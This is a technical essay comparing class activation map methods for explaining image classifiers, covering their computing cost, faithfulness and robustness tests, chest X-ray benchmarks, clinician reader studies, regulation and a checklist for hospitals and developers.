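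There is stronger evidence for removing channels than for masking images, because Ablation-CAM beat Grad-CAM on both scores in Jung and Oh's test. But LIFT-CAM did slightly better than Ablation-CAM, so this gain does not require hundreds of forward passes.

More computation can also produce a worse map. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster alternative to occlusion, which they had been using to explain a prostate cancer classifier. Occlusion covers one region of the image after another and reruns the network each time. On an NVIDIA A40 card, it took 1.06 seconds per tile of a tissue slide, while CAM took 0.04 and Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM took 0.08 each. Occlusion also used 36 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the three CAM methods used less than 1.6.

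The three fast methods did clearly better than occlusion on ROAD, a test that removes pixels and blends the gaps. Some of their advantage may come from their smoother maps, which ROAD favours. The test also covered only one classifier and ten patients. Even with these limits, there is no sign in the results that occlusion's 13- to 26-fold increase in computing time improved faithfulness.

### One image, an archive and a video

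For a single image on a workstation, any of these methods is fast enough. A user who studies a heatmap for a minute will hardly mind waiting 9 seconds for Score-CAM, but the same time could be used to test a map from a faster method. Deletion and insertion curves with steps of 5% together take about 40 forward passes per map, so testing one Grad-CAM map and 50 random maps on the same image takes about 2,040 passes. Score-CAM needs about as many to draw one map. Unlike a second heatmap, the test would show whether the Grad-CAM map beats chance on that image.

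Computing time matters more in an audit, for example when a hospital or a regulator wants to know what a classifier relied on across an archive of 100,000 images. With He and colleagues' times and one graphics card, the maps would take:

| Method | Time per image | Time for 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 13.6 ms | 23 minutes |
| Opti-CAM | 136 ms | 3.8 hours |
| CF-CAM | 712 ms | 20 hours |
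| Score-CAM | 9.3 s | 258 hours |

The gaps are similar on real workloads. In *What You See is What You Classify* (2022), Grad-CAM took 1.5 minutes to process 1,000 images with ResNet-50 on a Tesla P100, while RISE, which scores thousands of randomly masked copies of each image, took 3.7 hours. At these rates, 100,000 images would take 2.5 hours with Grad-CAM and 15 days with RISE. RISE was even slower in *SESS* (2022), taking more than 38 seconds per image on an NVIDIA T4. Krebs and colleagues cut the processing time for their 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours by switching to their own implementation of HiResCAM.

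Another option for an archive is to train a second network to draw the maps. The network in *What You See is What You Classify* took 47 seconds for the same 1,000 images, after up to two days of training. With two days of training included, it would take less total time than RISE after about 13,000 images, and less than Grad-CAM after about 4 million.

An auditor rarely needs to run a slow method such as Score-CAM on every image. A random sample of 1,000 images, which takes Score-CAM 2.6 hours, is enough to estimate how often it disagrees with Grad-CAM, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A small sample will probably miss rare faults, though. If the classifier relies on a scanner's label in 10 of the 100,000 images, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Eshghi and colleagues suggest using gradients where they are reliable, and masking or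 removal only where they are uncertain or inconsistent. This would limit the slow methods to suspicious images, provided that a fast test can find them.

Video at 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, including the classifier's forward pass. In He and colleagues' table, only Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ meet this limit. CF-CAM takes 712 milliseconds, so it could explain only about one frame in 22, although He and colleagues describe it as practical in real time.

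Even gradient methods can exceed the time limit on other hardware. On the 1080 Ti, Grad-CAM took 28 milliseconds and Grad-CAM++ took 46. In a CAM architecture, the original CAM is the obvious choice for video, because the classifier has to process each frame anyway and computing the map adds almost no time. The closed form makes Ablation-CAM nearly as fast.

### When to use a slower method

There is little reason to use a slower method with extra passes at the last layer of a CAM architecture, because the classifier weights already divide the score exactly among the positions. If the map looks wrong or unstable, it is more useful to test the network itself, for instance by covering the highlighted region and measuring the score.

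In a network such as VGG16, the gradient may be saturated or noisy, and a program can test this for each image. Removing channel $k$ should lower the score by about

$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}A^k_{ij}$$

if the gradient is a good guide to large changes. The program computes this prediction for the ten most active channels, then removes each of them and compares the actual fall in the score with the prediction. An eleventh run removes all ten together, because channels that can replace one another may show no effect when removed singly. The runs start from the stored feature maps, so in VGG16 all eleven take about a tenth of the computation of one forward pass.

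If the predictions are close, Grad-CAM's gradients are adequate for those channels, although averaging them over positions can still hide differences. HiResCAM avoids this averaging without extra computation. If the predictions are far off, LIFT-CAM or Ablation-CAM is worth trying before Score-CAM. Neither will help if the eleventh run shows that many channels have a joint effect that a single weight per channel can't capture. In that case, removing whole groups of channels or covering regions of the image is a more direct test.

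Slow methods are also justified when the user cannot access the network's internals. For example, a company may sell a diagnostic system that accepts an image and returns only a probability. Grad-CAM needs the gradients and feature maps, and Score-CAM needs the feature maps, so neither will work on such a system. RISE and occlusion can still produce a heatmap because they need only the output, although they require many forward passes.

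## What this means for medical imaging

Medical researchers and hospitals use heatmaps for three purposes. Before a classifier goes into use, developers look for shortcuts it may have learned, such as relying on the laterality labels on chest X-rays. Auditors check what a deployed classifier relied on across a large archive. Some products show a heatmap beside the diagnosis to support the doctor who reads the image.

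A developer needs faithful maps, even if they look wrong, and can use a method that takes ten seconds per image because there are only a few hundred images. An auditor also needs faithful maps, but the method must be fast enough to process an archive. The auditor's maps must be comparable between images, and ordinary rescaling prevents this by setting the maximum of every map to 1. They must also be robust, because if file compression changes the maps, a difference between two scanners can look like a difference in what the classifier relied on.

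A doctor judges one patient at a time, so a mapping method that is faithful on average may still mislead in a particular case. The map has to appear within seconds, and the doctor has to be able to tell from it when the classifier is wrong. Many doctors also expect the map to show where the disease is, which is a different task from explaining the classifier.

### Heatmaps as lesion detectors

Most clinical tests measure localisation, because it is easy to compare a map with a radiologist's outline. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020; final journal version October 2021) tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays. One had outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had boxes around pneumonia.

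They scored the maps by the area under the precision–recall curve, treating the brightness of each pixel as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the marked region. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1. For comparison, they also scored a network trained directly to locate the disease and the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which is the same picture for every patient.

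| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions, beat the average outline on both tasks. Grad-CAM did about as well as the average outline on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. The average outline uses neither the patient's image nor the classifier, which means the usual location of a disease can account for much of a localisation score.

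The networks in the last row had an advantage because they were trained on outlines that the classifiers were never given. We can learn little about explanation from their lead, but it supports Arun and colleagues' advice to train a detection or segmentation network if the goal is to locate the disease.

The second test, the randomisation check, compared each method's maps from before and after the network's weights were randomised. A method passed if these maps were less alike than maps of different patients usually are. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. XRAI, which located disease best, failed on both, so it was among the methods that depended least on what the network had learned. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad located the disease better with a random network than with the trained one.

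Arun and colleagues compared maps from two InceptionV3 networks trained separately on the same data. For pneumothorax, the average structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.643 for XRAI and below 0.5 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.976 for two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax. Two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different features, so low similarity is not necessarily a fault of the mapping method. InceptionV3 has a CAM architecture, so gradient noise can't explain the difference between the Grad-CAM maps if they came from the layer before the final pooling.

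In *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) examined classifiers for bone and joint images and again found no method that met all four of their criteria, but XRAI passed their sensitivity test. A result therefore applies to a method on a particular network and dataset, and a hospital can't assume it will hold for another product.

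### Grad-CAM against radiologists

Radiologists do not agree perfectly with one another, so a fair benchmark has to measure how closely they agree. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) does this for ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings on chest X-rays, and a separate group outlined them again. The researchers then scored both the second group and seven heatmap methods against the first group's outlines.

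The study scored the maps and the radiologists in two ways. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's brightest pixel, or the point the radiologist chose, falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best among the methods, but its intersection over union was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%).

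The average combines very different results for individual findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', while for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. The journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), reports that the gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

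The maps could locate a finding poorly even when the classifier recognised it well. The classifier recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Across all ten findings, maps overlapped the finding better when the classifier was more confident. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when confidence is high, but the rank correlation between confidence and overlap was only 0.285, and a classifier can be just as confident when it relies on a shortcut.

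### What a low overlap can mean

Overlap between a map and a radiologist's outline measures plausibility. It measures faithfulness only if the classifier uses the outlined area. A low overlap may mean that the classifier uses the lesion but the map fails to show this, that the classifier uses something else and the map correctly shows it, or that both the classifier and the map are wrong. Saporta and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to distinguish these cases by overlap alone.

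Arun and colleagues give an example in which a faithful map would score badly. A chest tube in an X-ray suggests that the patient has a pneumothorax, because doctors insert such tubes to treat it, but much of the tube may lie outside the outlined region. If the classifier relies on the tube, a faithful map marks the tube and scores low on overlap. A developer who then switched to a method with better overlap would hide the classifier's reliance on the tube.

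The network's design can narrow down the possible causes. DenseNet-121 has a CAM architecture, so for a single network of this kind, the contribution shown for each cell can't be wrong in a Grad-CAM map from the layer before pooling. It is still uncertain which pixels gave the cell its value.

The grid also limits the overlap any map can reach. Saporta and colleagues mention Grad-CAM maps of 14×14 cells enlarged to images about 2,000 pixels wide, which makes each cell about 143 pixels wide. If a lesion of 50×50 pixels lies within one cell and the map highlights only that cell, the overlap is 2,500/20,449, or 0.12, the highest possible on this grid. The hit rate is a less strict measure, but the brightest pixel may still miss a small lesion near the edge of the cell.

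High plausibility ratings from clinicians can also mislead. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier described in 2026. They gave the maps an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5 and judged that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected region. However, the network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the review left out misclassified images, where a shortcut is easier to notice.

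### Small changes to medical images

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, published online in November 2023, Zhang, Chao and colleagues used optimisation to find tiny changes to an X-ray after which the saliency map no longer matches the prediction. They tested seven saliency methods with two classifiers, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, on 202 chest X-rays.

In one experiment, researchers changed the classifiers' predictions while trying to keep the maps the same. The classifiers' average AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, so they ranked almost every sick patient below the healthy ones. The maps still resembled the originals, with an average SSIM of at least 0.76. In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept the AUC at 0.88 and altered the maps to resemble a square in the top right corner. The new maps' similarity to this target was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least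 0.82 for the other methods.

Grad-CAM was the hardest to redirect, but it was still clearly vulnerable. Both networks have a CAM architecture, so at the last layer the attack could work only through the feature maps.

The first experiment is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it looks, because ReLU and rescaling can hide a change that is present in the unprocessed values. Suppose four cells contribute 4, 2, 0 and −1 to a class score before the network averages them, and an altered image changes these values to 0.4, 0.2, −3 and −3. The average falls from 1.25 to −1.35, but after ReLU and rescaling both maps have the values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Showing the probability beside the map and using the same colour scale for all patients would restore some of the lost information.

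Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype without access to its internals, using images altered to mislead their own networks. Its average AUC fell by 8.6%, while its maps kept an SSIM above 0.88. Two radiologists then tried to pick the altered X-ray from each of 270 pairs of original and altered images. One was right in 23.3% of the pairs and the other in 44.8%. The researchers take this as proof that the changes are hard to see, and link the higher score to greater experience. But guessing would give about 50%, and 23.3% is too far below that to be chance. The less experienced radiologist may have left pairs unanswered, or may have seen a difference and mistaken the original for the altered image.

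Worst-case changes matter most when someone has a reason to deceive, such as a vendor who wants an auditor to see a harmless map. Ordinary damage is more relevant to daily use. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested both in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, a preprint led by researchers at the University of Genoa. They applied ten explanation methods to eight networks and three kinds of image: skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays.

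The attack changed each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 and had to leave the predicted class unchanged. On skin images with ResNet-50, the average SSIM between maps from before and after the attack was 0.29 for plain gradients, 0.53 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. The table shows how ordinary image damage changed the Grad-CAM maps of the skin images.

| Damage | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 map SSIM | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 map SSIM |
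|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Repetto and colleagues conclude that maps can change substantially while predictions stay the same. This is clearly true of the attack. But compression and speckle noise also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 14 to 19 percentage points, so many predictions must have changed, and a faithful map should change with them. Lower contrast is the fairest of the three tests because it hardly affected accuracy, and it caused little change in the maps.

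The maps from VGG16 changed more than those from ResNet-50 under all three kinds of damage. Gradient noise in VGG16 could explain this, but the evidence is weak because the two networks also have different features and grids. Combining the original weights with the damaged image's feature maps would test this explanation.

The preprint names SmoothGrad as the most robust method for convolutional networks, partly because its maps had the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance. That distance favours maps with few bright pixels. If values run from 0 to 1, two maps of a 224×224 image that each light up 1% of the pixels, with none in common, are only 32 apart. Two maps that each light up half the image and differ in a tenth of the pixels are 71 apart. By the preprint's measure of spatial agreement, which compares smoothed maps, Grad-CAM++ was steadier than SmoothGrad under ordinary damage to the skin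 images.

Unlike the gradient-noise test that He and colleagues ran on tuberculosis X-rays, these tests change the image, so they are closer to what happens in a hospital. Neither study used class activation maps to check whether the classifier had become less reliable. That would be a useful next step, because an unstable map can reflect an unstable network.

### What clinicians do with the maps

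Even a faithful and stable map is useful only if it changes what people do, and it may not. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gives the best evidence of this. It was a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

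Each participant first judged two cases alone and then six with predictions from an AI model, which was deliberately biased in three of them. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations of the biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

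Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of that loss, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave accuracy about 4 points lower than without AI.

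Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had chosen explanations they considered obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. They had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction. The study used an online survey, and its participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better. Still, it shows that readers can fail to act on a map even when it reveals that the model is wrong.

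The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that clinicians generally give heatmaps good ratings in questionnaires, but the most rigorous studies show less benefit. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% changed for the worse.

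Clinicians do not always like the maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained of broad, generic highlights and of bright areas away from the diseased muscle. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Distrust does not necessarily protect patients. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

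### The case for heatmaps

Some reader studies are more favourable. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists judged 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. However, the maps always came second, and people tend to be quicker and more accurate the second time they see an image. A group that read the images twice without maps would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

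In another 2026 study, *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, the six intensive-care doctors also recorded a diagnosis before they saw the heatmap. This order resembles using AI as a second reader, but it cannot separate the effect of the heatmap from the effects of the AI's answer and a second look.

Whether an explanation helps also seems to depend on its form and the reader's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that marked features in the patient's own X-ray improved radiologists' accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples did, and a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. A map that directs a trainee's attention to a lesion can be useful even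 if it explains the classifier badly, but a lesion detector would be better for that purpose.

The case for heatmaps is strongest during model development. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, along with generative networks, to examine classifiers for COVID-19 pneumonia. A developer has time to look at several hundred maps and can test any suspicion by altering the image. A bright spot on the bones is easy to dismiss in one X-ray, as Jabbour and colleagues' participants apparently did, but hard to miss when it appears in 200 X-rays of elderly patients. The developer can then retrain the model before any patient is affected.

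A class activation map can suggest that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but it can't rule this out. Some shortcuts affect the whole image, such as the overall brightness typical of a portable scanner, and so have no specific location for the map to highlight. A map also can't distinguish a classifier that recognises a diseased lung from one that reacts to an irrelevant texture in the same place.

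### What regulators ask for

Jabbour and colleagues ran their study partly because regulatory guidance had called for explanations to protect against errors in AI models. The main official texts on transparency are less specific. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. Neither article requires heatmaps, and in October 2026 these duties did not yet apply to medical devices.

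In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The regulators recommend that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They do not prescribe heatmaps, but a manufacturer that supplies them should be able to say what they show and how it tested them.

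### Checks before relying on a map

A developer can run all of the following checks. A hospital can run those that need only images, predictions and finished maps, and can ask the vendor for the results of the rest.

1. Find out which method, layer and target the software uses, and whether the gradient at that layer varies between patients. If it does not, there is no gradient noise to filter.

2. Run the randomisation check on the network's last layers. The new maps should resemble the originals no more than maps of different patients do. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a 2026 study, randomising the last block changed the predicted class in a third to two thirds of the images, but maps from the method LeGrad kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals.

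3. Run deletion tests on local images, with a random control and several ways of filling the gaps. In the breast MRI study, the filling decided whether Grad-CAM could be told apart from chance.

4. Plant a shortcut. Add a small mark to most of the training images that show the disease, train a copy of the classifier, and confirm that removing the mark lowers its score. The maps should then highlight the mark. This is one of the few tests in which the developer knows what the network relies on.

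5. If the maps are supposed to locate disease, compare them with a baseline. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, a 2026 brain-imaging study, compares the share of the map's brightness inside the lesion with the lesion's share of the image. For a lesion that covers 5% of the image, a uniform map scores 5%. The average outline is a harder baseline, and the map should beat that too.

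6. Save the same scans at different compression levels and contrasts, and compare the maps only where the probability stays nearly the same. If a map moves, cover the old and the new bright region in turn to see which one the score depends on.

7. Examine false alarms and missed cases as well as correct answers. The 2025 *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions. For images, this means looking for places that light up mainly when the classifier is wrong.

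8. Test the maps on the people who will use them. One group should see the prediction alone and another the prediction with the map, in random order and with enough wrong predictions to show whether the map helps readers to reject them. The outcome to measure is the accuracy of their diagnoses, because clinicians may rate a map highly and still follow the classifier into an error.
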